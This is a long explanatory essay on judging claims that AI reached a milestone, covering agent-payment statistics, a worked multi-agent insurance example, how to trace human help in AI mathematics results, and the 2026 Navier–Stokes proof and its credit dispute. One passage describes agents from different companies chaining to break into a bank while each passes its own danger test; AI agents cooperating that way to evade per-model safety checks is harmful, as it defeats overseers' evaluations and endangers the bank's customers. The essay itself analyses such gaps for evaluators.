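Many of the public figures come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. When a program requests a paid resource, the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to the dollar), and an intermediary called a facilitator records it on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. The researchers then traced who funded each wallet and where the money went.

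| Kind of payment | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop | 21.20% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of wallets | 63.78% |
| Unattributed: the money may have reached an independent party | 15.02% |

Fictitious payments made up more than half the value, which leaves at most $20.3 million that operators weren't shown to have faked. Only $187,861 was shown to have reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name. At a salary of $60,000 a year, $20.3 million would cover about 440 people for the period, and $187,861 would cover about four.

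Operators can inflate the count because the facilitators pay the fees, which came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. Ling and colleagues checked whether money left the payer's own group of wallets, because the usual signs of fraud, such as regular timing and identical small amounts, also appear in honest agents' payments. Most of the payments formed star shapes around single operators, unlike payments in a marketplace.

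The totals also depend on what counts as an agent payment. On the blockchain, an x402 payment looks the same as any other stablecoin transfer of the same authorised type, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats counts of such transfers as upper limits on the number of x402 payments. Ling and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only transfers that went through known facilitators. Without that filter, the number of payments would have been less than 3% higher, but their value would have been $772 million instead of $44 million.

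Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected later data on August 3 for *The Web4 Agent Economy*. They found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about 5 cents each. They didn't separate out payments that operators made to themselves, so these figures too may overstate independent trade.

Jin and colleagues also counted 386,665 agent identities in a public registry, of which 20,922 offered a service through MCP. One blockchain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the user feedback on agents, so a large number of registrations isn't evidence of heavy use.

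These records also miss a lot of cooperation, because agents inside one company don't need to pay one another and companies can bill one another by monthly invoice. So payment counts can't date a milestone, and the data don't show that agents rarely work together.

### A worked example: three agents and a flooded restaurant

Suppose that a pipe bursts in a restaurant and the owner wants to claim on the insurance. In this invented case, three companies run the agents that handle the claim:

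- a bookkeeping agent finds the receipts for ruined food and equipment;
- a surveying agent estimates the repairs from photographs;
- a claims agent, run by a broker, works out what the policy covers and files the claim.

The claims agent receives the owner's request, finds the other two agents in a public directory and pays them. Each agent fails every time it tries the whole task alone.

In January the chain wins its first payout after a human surveyor corrects the repair estimate. On February 9 it wins one without human help. To find out how reliable the chain is, a tester replays 100 old claims in a copy of the insurer's website, where no one can lose money. The chain gets 71 right on March 15 and 86 on June 15.

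**Whether, when and by whom.** The answer depends on the wording of the milestone.

| Milestone | Reached? | When | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI has handled a flood claim without human help" | Yes, if an ecosystem counts | February 9 | The chain |
| "AI can handle at least 80% of flood claims without human help" | Probably, if an ecosystem counts | Between March 15 and June 15 | The chain |
| "One AI system can handle at least 80% of flood claims without human help" | Not shown | No date | Nobody yet |
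| "AGI has arrived" | No, since this is one kind of task | No date | Nobody |

The second milestone has no exact date. A straight line between the two test scores crosses 80% around May 9, but the June score has a margin of error of about seven points, so even a crossing by June is uncertain. A judge should name the period between tests rather than a single day. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest monitoring the trend if the change is continuous.

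Everyone involved may miss the change. If the chain succeeds only when all three agents do, and their failures are independent, its success rate is p³, where p is each agent's success rate. If p rises from 89% to 95%, the chain's success rate rises from about 70% to 86%. Each company sees its own product improve by only six percentage points, which is hardly worth announcing.

Before crediting the chain with a new ability, the judge should find out why each agent fails alone. The claims agent may fail only because it can't open the restaurant's accounts. To check, the tester can give it the other agents' tools and records and repeat the 100 claims. If it gets 85 right, one system can do the task, and the other companies were supplying access. If it gets 30, the chain combines skills that no single agent has in full.

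The broker would mislead people by announcing that its AI handles flood claims, because its agent does only a third of the job. The judge should credit the three agents by name and version, and note that they worked at the owner's request. Nobody has promised to keep the agents working together. If the surveying company doubles its price in July and the broker stops using it, the chain can no longer handle claims, even though the models haven't changed.

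The same arrangement creates a problem for safety rules. Suppose three agents from different companies could break into a bank by working in a chain, but none could do it alone. Each company would test its own agent, find that it can't do this, and conclude that it hasn't crossed a danger threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest learning from corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as one entity without blaming a particular employee. But a firm has a registered name and address, whereas this chain might exist only for an afternoon. Regulators could make one company responsible in advance, perhaps the one whose agent accepted the job and hired the others.

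## Finding the human contribution in a claim

In the flood-claim example, a human surveyor corrected the repair estimate in January, so that month's payout didn't count as the agents' own work. A condition that the AI work autonomously is of little use unless someone can find out what people did, and a judge of a real announcement usually learns about such help only if the company mentions it.

People can help before, during and after a run, and most kinds of help leave a trace. A judge can send the requests in the last column to whoever makes the claim.

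| When | What people may have done | Trace it leaves | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Chosen a problem likely to give way | A list of problems tried | The whole list, including failures |
| Before | Built a harness for this task | Code and prompts | The code, and the date its authors stopped changing it |
| Before | Supplied private data, drafts or unpublished results | Files the system could open | An inventory of everything it could read |
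| During | Given hints | Messages to the system | Every prompt, with its time |
| During | Split the problem into parts | A plan or list of lemmas | The first version of the plan, and who wrote it |
| During | Moved effort from one approach to another | Jumps in computing per approach | Logs of who moved it and why |
| During | Stopped and restarted | Gaps in the numbering of runs | The number of runs and why each ended |
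| After | Picked the best output | Unused drafts | The number of drafts and who chose |
| After | Repaired mistakes | Differences from the raw output | The raw output |
| After | Checked the result | Reviewers' notes | Who checked, and what they found |
| After | Written it up | Edit history | The first draft |

If the claimant won't answer for one of the rows, the judge should assume that people may have helped there.

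### Before the run

Choosing the problem is the easiest contribution to overlook, because it happens before anyone types a prompt. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database then listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of them right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant, and nine of those already had solutions in the literature. That left four new results, two of which settled only part of a problem. A company could truthfully announce "AI solves open Erdős problems" based on those four without mentioning the other 696.

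Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announcements of this kind "a numerator without a denominator". They draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who also complained that companies often don't disclose their costs, the guidance people gave or how much of a solution had already been published. Their own test fixed the number of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, picked 68 hard and interesting problems, and each model got one attempt at each with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

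In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model and reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that they form 372 families of results, so dividing 722 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI credited no human authors, but that doesn't show who drew up the list of problems.

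A system can also use other people's earlier work that nobody gave it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found published papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Private material is harder to trace than published papers. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI used two mathematicians' unpublished work in its Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without a list of what the system could read.

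### During the run

A short hint can matter a great deal. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds it harder to work out what the crucial lemmas of a proof should say than to prove them. So a person who types "first show that the sequence is bounded" may have done the hardest part of the work.

The wording of a task can contain a hint that is easy to miss, as Shepherd's thesis shows. In 2011, Shepherd's supervisor gave Shepherd two papers and asked for a combination of their techniques. Shepherd recently tried the same problem with AI to test what an ordinary user can do. Anyone who repeats the test has to decide whether to give the AI the two papers as well, because doing so reveals which methods to use.

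People who follow a result closely may still describe its autonomy differently. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of a proof found by AI in January 2026, states that AI resolved the problem "fully" and "autonomously". Tao wrote that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Only the transcript would show whether that feedback was trivial, such as a request to reread the question, or pointed to the flaw in the argument.

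The clearest claims of autonomy list what people did instead of just calling the system autonomous. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of agents that proved 4,257 lemmas about a system for checking software. The run took about 380 hours and needed no human action after the launch. Nobody looked at a goal, wrote a step of a proof or restarted the program. These details answer all the "during" rows of the table. The "before" rows still matter, because people designed the team and decided which lemmas it should prove.

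### After the run

When a system produces several answers, whoever chooses among them contributes to the result. The contribution can be hard to see because the chosen answer may contain nothing a person wrote.

The first round of First Proof, a test run by academic mathematicians, gives a measure of how much people add by choosing among an AI's solutions. In February 2026 the mathematicians released ten questions from their own research, a week before they published the answers (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Google DeepMind tried the questions with two versions of Aletheia. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody intervened while the solutions were being generated. Most of the experts consulted judged that one version solved four problems and the other solved five. The published headline is six because the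 team named one preferred solution for each problem, and the team acknowledges using its own expertise to do so.

OpenAI entered the same round with an internal model. OpenAI said that its staff suggested strategies for retrying, asked for more detail after experts had commented, and passed material between the model and ChatGPT, and that for some problems they presented the best of a few attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the effort as a "chaotic sprint" with human prompting that broke the rules. OpenAI thought six of its solutions were probably right, and experts accepted five. A table listing six for Aletheia and five for OpenAI would not show that the two companies allowed their staff to do very different things.

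Repairs and writing are easier to check if the claimant keeps the raw output. People wrote the final versions of the papers in which Aletheia played a large part, on the principle that only a person can take responsibility for a paper's contents. For Erdős problem 728, AI had produced a proof in Lean, and the write-up's author had ChatGPT draft much of the explanation and then checked it by hand. Who writes the paper doesn't change who found the proof, so a judge can usually give the write-up little weight unless the milestone requires a finished paper.

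### Ways of reporting the human share

Several groups have proposed standard ways to disclose what people did.

| Scheme | Who fills it in | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science checklist | The paper's human authors | Share of the work done by AI at each of four stages | Attempts that nobody submitted |
| DeepMind's interaction cards and levels | The developer | Each exchange between people and AI, the level of autonomy and the importance of the result | Runs that have no card |
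| First Proof, second and third batches | The organisers | Results of runs that nobody could steer | How much expertise went into the harness |
| Wiki on Erdős problems | Volunteers | Kind of AI contribution to each problem | Failures that nobody reports |

#### The Agents4Science checklist

Agents4Science was a conference in October 2025 at which AI systems were the main authors and also reviewed the papers. Authors had to rate AI's part in each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. A stage was rated A if people did at least 95% of the work, B if people did 50–95%, C if AI did 50–95%, and D if AI did at least 95%.

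Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions had every stage in category D, compared with 14.9% of the 48 accepted papers. They take the drop to suggest that better papers had more human involvement. About one in eight of the fully AI-made papers was accepted, compared with about one in five of the rest, but with so few papers, chance could explain the gap. The categories are also the authors' own estimates, and the conference required a leading role for AI, which gave them a reason to overstate its share.

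A percentage is a poor measure of who did the work at some stages. If a person proposes a hypothesis in one sentence and an AI expands it to three pages, the AI has written 98% of the words, but that figure doesn't show who developed the hypothesis. The checklist is better at showing where people were involved. They contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental designs than to the analysis and writing.

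#### Interaction cards and levels

Feng and colleagues propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists in order what people asked and what the AI returned. The card for a paper on quantities called eigenweights, from arithmetic geometry, has three human entries. Each is a request for Aletheia to calculate the eigenweights for a different family of cases, and Aletheia's answer was fully correct each time. According to the card for another paper, by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and people worked out the details.

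Under the proposal, results are also rated for autonomy, from H (mainly human) through C (collaboration) to A (essentially autonomous), and for importance, from 0 (an exercise) to 4 (a breakthrough of a generation). DeepMind rated the eigenweights paper A2, which means autonomous and publishable. It rated three of its four new Erdős results A0 and the fourth A1. Rating importance separately is better because "autonomous" by itself would cover both a student exercise and a landmark theorem.

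The company fills in its own cards, and they cover successes. To address this, Feng and colleagues publish raw prompts and outputs and report the failures on the 700 Erdős problems, which the cards omit.

#### First Proof

First Proof bars the AI from relying on people for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of the problem. In the first round, the organisers asked for complete transcripts but couldn't check what participants had done. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomy as "not verified" in that round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

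In the second round, in May and June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They copied each team's code to their own rented servers, gave each system all ten problems in one file and allowed it 24 hours without further contact. They published the logs. Thirty experts then reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Together, the four systems produced at least one passing solution to seven of the ten problems.

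According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the third round, in October, kept the 24-hour limit and the ban on interactive help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct solutions for the harness ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, and four, three and none for the other three systems.

This is the only scheme in the table that doesn't depend on the claimant's account of the run. Its scope is narrow, though, because people chose the questions and had already proved the answers. The organisers say they have no concrete way yet to test whether an AI can pose interesting questions. Running the systems also can't show how much a team knew about mathematics when it wrote its harness.

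#### The wiki on Erdős problems

Tao started a public wiki that tracks what AI has contributed to Erdős problems. It sorts contributions by kind, so new proofs are listed separately from rediscovered papers. Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

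The figures are from the early months, and AI has since solved some of the famous problems on the list, including the unit distance conjecture. The wiki's method is still useful because volunteers can move an entry when somebody finds an older solution, whereas companies don't normally revise their press releases.

#### Autonomy levels for research

Other scales number their levels of autonomy, but the numbers don't match. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics, goes up to level 5, where the AI chooses its own research questions and divides up the resources. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) stops at level 4, where a person still reads the reports from time to time and changes the priorities. A system said to work at "the highest level of autonomy" could therefore be one that people steer every few days.

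Companies that report levels usually give totals for all their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that totals can conceal projects in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 90 of the 100 tasks. People may lead one task in every project, or they may run one project and have no part in the other nine. The total is 90% in both cases, but only in the second do whole projects run without people.

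### Claims from other fields

#### Sakana's AI Scientist

In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper written entirely by its system, the AI Scientist-v2, had passed peer review. Sakana had submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One of them averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

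People gave the system the workshop's topic, read the papers it generated and chose three to submit, but didn't edit them. One acceptance out of three is therefore not the system's success rate. If the staff had chosen from thirty papers (an invented number) and none of the others was good enough to be accepted, the rate would be one in thirty. The first version of the AI Scientist, in 2024, cost about $15 a paper, so large batches are cheap to make. The acceptance was also at a workshop, and Sakana itself pointed out that workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

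*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) makes a more modest claim for another system. Its developers also had a paper accepted, at the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026, but they say that they used the system as a tool and that people thoroughly checked and edited the paper. This is a good disclosure by the table's standards, and it means the paper is weak evidence of what the system can do alone.

#### The physics result with GPT-5.2

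In February 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had derived a new result in theoretical physics, a formula for how gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, scatter. Human physicists had chosen the question and worked out very complicated expressions by hand for cases with up to six particles. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these and guessed a formula for any number of particles. A second system, which OpenAI called an "internal scaffolded version" of GPT-5.2, worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists then checked the solution by hand.

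The headline named one model, but the work took two systems and several physicists. The sequence of steps is clear, but OpenAI didn't explain the harness that turned the model into a system that could work for 12 hours. Outsiders were also unsure what kind of proof it was. In *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, a forum thread started by Huschenbeth (2026), Lean users discussed whether "formal proof" meant one that a computer had checked, and concluded that it probably meant an ordinary written argument.

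It would be fair to credit GPT-5.2 Pro with finding the general formula from cases that people had worked out by hand, and an internal system with proving it. OpenAI could have tested separately whether GPT-5.2 Pro could find the formula without those cases.

#### Shares of code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Other companies have since reported much larger shares. Google's researchers had earlier that year explained how they measured AI's share in their code editor:

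share = A / (A + T)

where A is the number of characters that engineers accept from AI suggestions and T is the number they type by hand. Copied and pasted text doesn't count.

An engineer might spend a morning deciding how a payment system should handle refunds, then accept 900 characters of AI code and type 100. The AI's share of the code would be 90%, and it would still be 90% if the AI had also decided how to handle refunds. A company where agents type all the code could report 100% and still need all its engineers. A high share is therefore not evidence of an automated coder, which has to replace the coding staff. A better measure is how many finished changes went into use without anyone specifying, correcting or approving them.

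#### A person behind the machine

Sometimes a person does the work that an audience credits to the machine. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and reporters later learned that remote human operators had been helping the robots. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They allege that Nate told investors its AI completed purchases automatically, when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

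The claimant controls the logs in such a case, so the judge needs tests that don't rely on them. A hidden workforce tends to slow down at night and when many requests arrive together. The judge can send 500 orders in one minute at 3 a.m. in the suspected workers' time zone and compare the delays with those for a single order at noon. If a robot's computer is on board, the robot can repeat its demonstration in a room that blocks radio signals. Otherwise the judge has to inspect whatever the robot connects to.

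### Whether the result needed the people

The checklist shows how much people did, but not whether the AI would have reached the milestone without them. A person can spend months rewriting a proof that was already correct, or save a failing run with one remark.

DeepMind's scale mixes these two questions. Level H covers work that the human authors could have done themselves, which is a judgement about what would have happened without the AI. But Feng and colleagues also assign level H when talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea and the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own, even though the research might not have happened without the AI.

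Human help may also only reduce the amount of computing an AI needs. Two researchers worked by hand with Gemini 3 Deep Think, a public model, on the tenth problem of the first round of First Proof, sampling its outputs and combining the best ones. They reached the best possible bound on computing time, which one version of Aletheia had also reached without help but with much more computing. Their work was essential to their own run, but Aletheia's run shows that an AI could get the result without it.

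Three kinds of rerun can test whether a result depended on people:

- **Without the expert.** The tester gives the same system the bare problem, with the same budget and an unchanged harness.
- **With a novice.** Someone who can operate the system, but can't supply ideas about the subject, takes the expert's place.
- **Without one hint.** The tester repeats the run with every message except one.

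#### Reruns without the expert

One failed rerun doesn't show that the expert was necessary, because a system that can do something may not do it every time. In extra attempts outside their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom had GPT-6 Astra attempt the same Erdős problems repeatedly. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, but problem 548 in only one of three. If the true success rate for a problem is one in three, three reruns will all fail about 30% of the time.

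The budget has to stay the same with and without the hint, because extra attempts can replace a hint. Suppose an expert's hint raises the chance of success from 2% to 40%. Without the hint, 25 independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. If a computer can check the answers, 24 extra attempts can therefore replace the hint. If the system can never solve the problem without the hint, no number of attempts will replace it.

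In a related test, DeepMind gave the same prompts to Gemini Deep Think, a different agent with the same underlying model. It solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, using about twice the computing, but failed on all three prompts behind the eigenweights paper. This is good evidence that Aletheia's harness mattered for that paper, but the test doesn't show how much the human contribution mattered, because both agents received prompts that people had written.

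The reruns have to happen early because a system with internet access can look up a solution once it is public. Feng and colleagues call research problems effectively "single use" for this reason. A company can still do a fair rerun later if it keeps the old model and cuts it off from the web, but an outsider usually can't. A judge should therefore ask for the reruns before the company publishes the result.

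#### Reruns with a novice

In spring 2026 an amateur mathematician, Liam Price, ran something close to this test. Physics World reports that he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, and the model solved it. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), Tao called the result "a nice achievement" but thought it too early to judge its long-term importance.

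Price supplied no mathematical ideas during the run, which strongly supports the claim that the model found the proof. But someone had to choose the problem, and a novice can't reliably tell a correct proof from a wrong one that reads well. If a novice sends fifty outputs to experts and they find one that works, the experts contributed by selecting it. The tester should therefore count how many outputs the novice submits, or have a program check them.

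#### Reruns without one hint

Removing one hint at a time seems the most precise test, but it can mislead when the hints interact. In an invented example, an expert gave two hints and the system then succeeded 60% of the time.

| Hints in the rerun | Success rate if either hint is enough | Success rate if the system needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 60% |
| Only the first | 60% | 0% |
| Only the second | 60% | 0% |
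| Neither | 0% | 0% |

If either hint is enough, removing one changes nothing, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the expert didn't matter. If the system needs both, removing either one eliminates the result, so each hint seems to account for all of it. The tester should therefore also remove all the hints at once. Nobody can calculate that an expert contributed, say, 30% of a discovery, because the shares of the separate hints need not add up to the whole.

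### Whom "unaided" should be compared with

A common reply is that human researchers don't work unaided either. They read, ask colleagues, give talks and answer referees. A rule that disqualified an AI for getting one question from a reviewer would also disqualify most published mathematics.

In their report on First Proof, Feng and colleagues ask whether a proof is still autonomous if a reviewer asks for clarification and the AI then fills in the details. They lean towards yes, provided that the full transcript is public and the reviewer adds no mathematical ideas. But they note that at this level it takes an expert to know which step to question. One way around this is to write the questions before the run and put them to every solution, so that they can't point to the weak step in a particular proof. Aletheia's final stage did something similar, with a fixed prompt that told the model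 to check each proof line by line.

The reply is weaker for ideas, because researchers who get a crucial idea from a colleague usually don't claim the result as theirs alone. One of the papers in Feng and colleagues' collection began with computer scientists who asked number theorists for help with a fact they needed. Carlo Pagano proved it and became a co-author. If a person gives an AI the same amount of help, a judge should describe the result as joint work. The same standard should apply to the AI's contributions, some of which Feng and colleagues acknowledge would normally have earned a person co-authorship.

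The baseline also depends on which person the milestone compares the AI with. A master's student whose supervisor picks the problem and the two papers to combine has still written a thesis, so a milestone about matching master's students can allow an AI the same help. Professors are expected to find their own problems, so if the AI is supposed to match a professor, the judge should count choosing the problem as part of the work and check who chose it.

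## Judging a claim: two Millennium Prize problems solved with AI in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven open problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman solved one in 2003, and the other six stayed open until 2026, when two more were solved. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

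Both proofs have passed computer checks in Lean, so a judge can set the mathematics aside and ask what produced them. Accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof differ on this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its title and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line below. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits the company. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes "the output of mathematicians and AI models working together".

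### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Millennium problem asks whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its core speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite.

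Many copies of an internal OpenAI model worked on the problem in groups. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. These agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

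#### Computing and cost

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages to solve Navier–Stokes. Across all the problems OpenAI tried, they wrote about 300 billion tokens and sent 4.9 million messages. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. The table applies that price to the Navier–Stokes share.

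| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours, at most | 10,000 × 88 | 880,000, or about 100 years |
| Tokens written per agent | 130 billion / 10,000 | 13 million |
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million / 10,000 | 270 |
| Average writing speed | 13 million tokens in 88 hours | 41 tokens a second |
| Price of the tokens written | 130,000 million-token units × $50 | $6.5 million |
| Price per agent | $6.5 million / 10,000 | $650 |

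These figures are rough. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through, so the number of agent-hours is probably lower. The 130 billion tokens may include the work of groups that tried the problem and failed, in which case each agent in the successful group wrote fewer than 13 million. The price excludes the tokens the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. But the order of magnitude is probably right. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

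A spending limit could therefore change whether this proof counts as reaching a milestone. If the milestone had capped spending at $1 million, the value of the prize, the agents could have written about 20 billion tokens, or 15% of what they used.

#### Why "one model solved it" is wrong

Reports on the proof change what they count as the AI without saying so. TechSpot credits an unreleased AI model with solving the problem, then in the next sentence refers to as many as 10,000 coordinated agents.

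If "one model" means one running copy, one model could not have done the work, because a single agent writing 41 tokens a second would have needed about a hundred years to write 130 billion tokens.

If it means one set of weights, the claim is still wrong. OpenAI was training the model throughout and switched the agents to a later version when one became available. OpenAI's staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to combine the groups' results, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean version. The system would also fail the same-configuration test for a unified system, because staff changed the model version and the prompts during the work.

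All four letters of Zhu and Cai's notation matter here. M changed at least once. H included the groups of agents and their messages. E included a stored copy of the internet, which let the agents read earlier research. U was the OpenAI staff, who set the objective and told many agents to drop other problems and work on this one. OpenAI credited the proof to "an internal OpenAI system", which is more accurate than "a model".

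Nobody can tell how much the group contributed, as opposed to the model or the budget, because OpenAI doesn't report a run by one agent or by 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. During the actual run, OpenAI's staff also added agents, upgraded the model, supplied a related proof and combined the groups' ideas, and any of these changes could have been decisive.

A side result suggests that some famous problems need far fewer agents. OpenAI also gave its agents the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that such a fluid can break down even with no external force. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes.

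#### What OpenAI's staff did

OpenAI's account is detailed enough to list the human decisions, including several of the kinds that are easy to overlook.

| When | What staff decided | Mathematical content |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | To try every open Millennium problem, after hearing rumours that two had fallen | None, but the rumours suggested that some were within reach |
| Before the run | To give separate groups the versions of the problem that would prove smoothness (A and B) and those that would disprove it (C and D) | Only the options in the official statement |
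| Before the run | To add "easier" problems, including Euler | A stepping stone that specialists already knew |
| During the run | To move agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and to give them the Euler proof | A judgement about which problem was closest to a solution |
| During the run | To switch to a later version of the model | None |
| During the run | To ask for varied approaches, then combine the groups' best insights with Codex | Selection among the agents' own ideas |
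| After the run | To have GPT-6 Astra formalize the proof | None |

None of these decisions supplied a step of the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who spoke for the project, has said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The decision to move agents after the Euler result is the most important on the list because it required research taste. Someone had to see that one success made another more likely and bet millions of dollars on that judgment.

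A model might have been able to make that decision too. When Claude tried the Riemann hypothesis in August, an orchestrating copy of Claude, not a person, briefed a sub-agent called E2, according to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026). E2 found that the suggested route led nowhere, then reached a result by a route the brief hadn't mentioned. OpenAI could test whether its managers mattered by rerunning Navier–Stokes with a copy of the model in charge of the groups, the same budget and no access to the published proof.

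The proof also relied on work by people outside OpenAI. The European Mathematical Society points out that the proof's strategy is closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. This shouldn't disqualify the AI, but the agents didn't invent their approach from nothing.

#### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

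Alpöge worked on related problems for almost a year with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University. They used Claude and Codex extensively and had a breakthrough on August 15, according to Willison. Their result was also about the Euler equations, but with a smooth external force. Buckmaster announced it, along with a statement accusing OpenAI of misconduct, the night before OpenAI published its proof. Bubeck replied on September 8.

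| Point | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The approach | OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method | Rumours prompted the effort, but neither staff nor agents saw the pair's work before its release |
| The pair's drafts in Codex | OpenAI's model may have benefited from them | Nobody accessed specific user data, but de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products may have helped improve its models, which is "unlikely" |
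| Human input | Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" was untrue | The team lacked the expertise to contribute to the mathematics |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said that he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, and was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof |
| "Why would you ruin your career?" | A threat | An "extremely poor choice of words", for which Bubeck apologised |

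OpenAI adds that it offered a joint announcement that would have recognised the pair's priority. It says it had believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only in those talks that their result was about Euler. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Bubeck. TNW notes that these are competing accounts of private conversations and that no independent process has tested them.

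Human input affects whether AI reached a milestone, but most of the dispute is about credit and conduct, which don't. Both sides may be right about the human input, because they seem to be counting different things. If Bubeck's description is accurate, the staff contributed little mathematics, but by OpenAI's own account they managed the run extensively.

If a model learned an unpublished idea from the Codex drafts, people also supplied part of the solution, even though nobody typed the idea into a prompt. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, according to Bubeck, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. The similarity is weak evidence of a leak, because Córdoba and his colleagues had published the approach and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. According to TNW, it would help to see the agents'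 logs and to know which OpenAI plans the two mathematicians had and whether those plans allowed training on their drafts.

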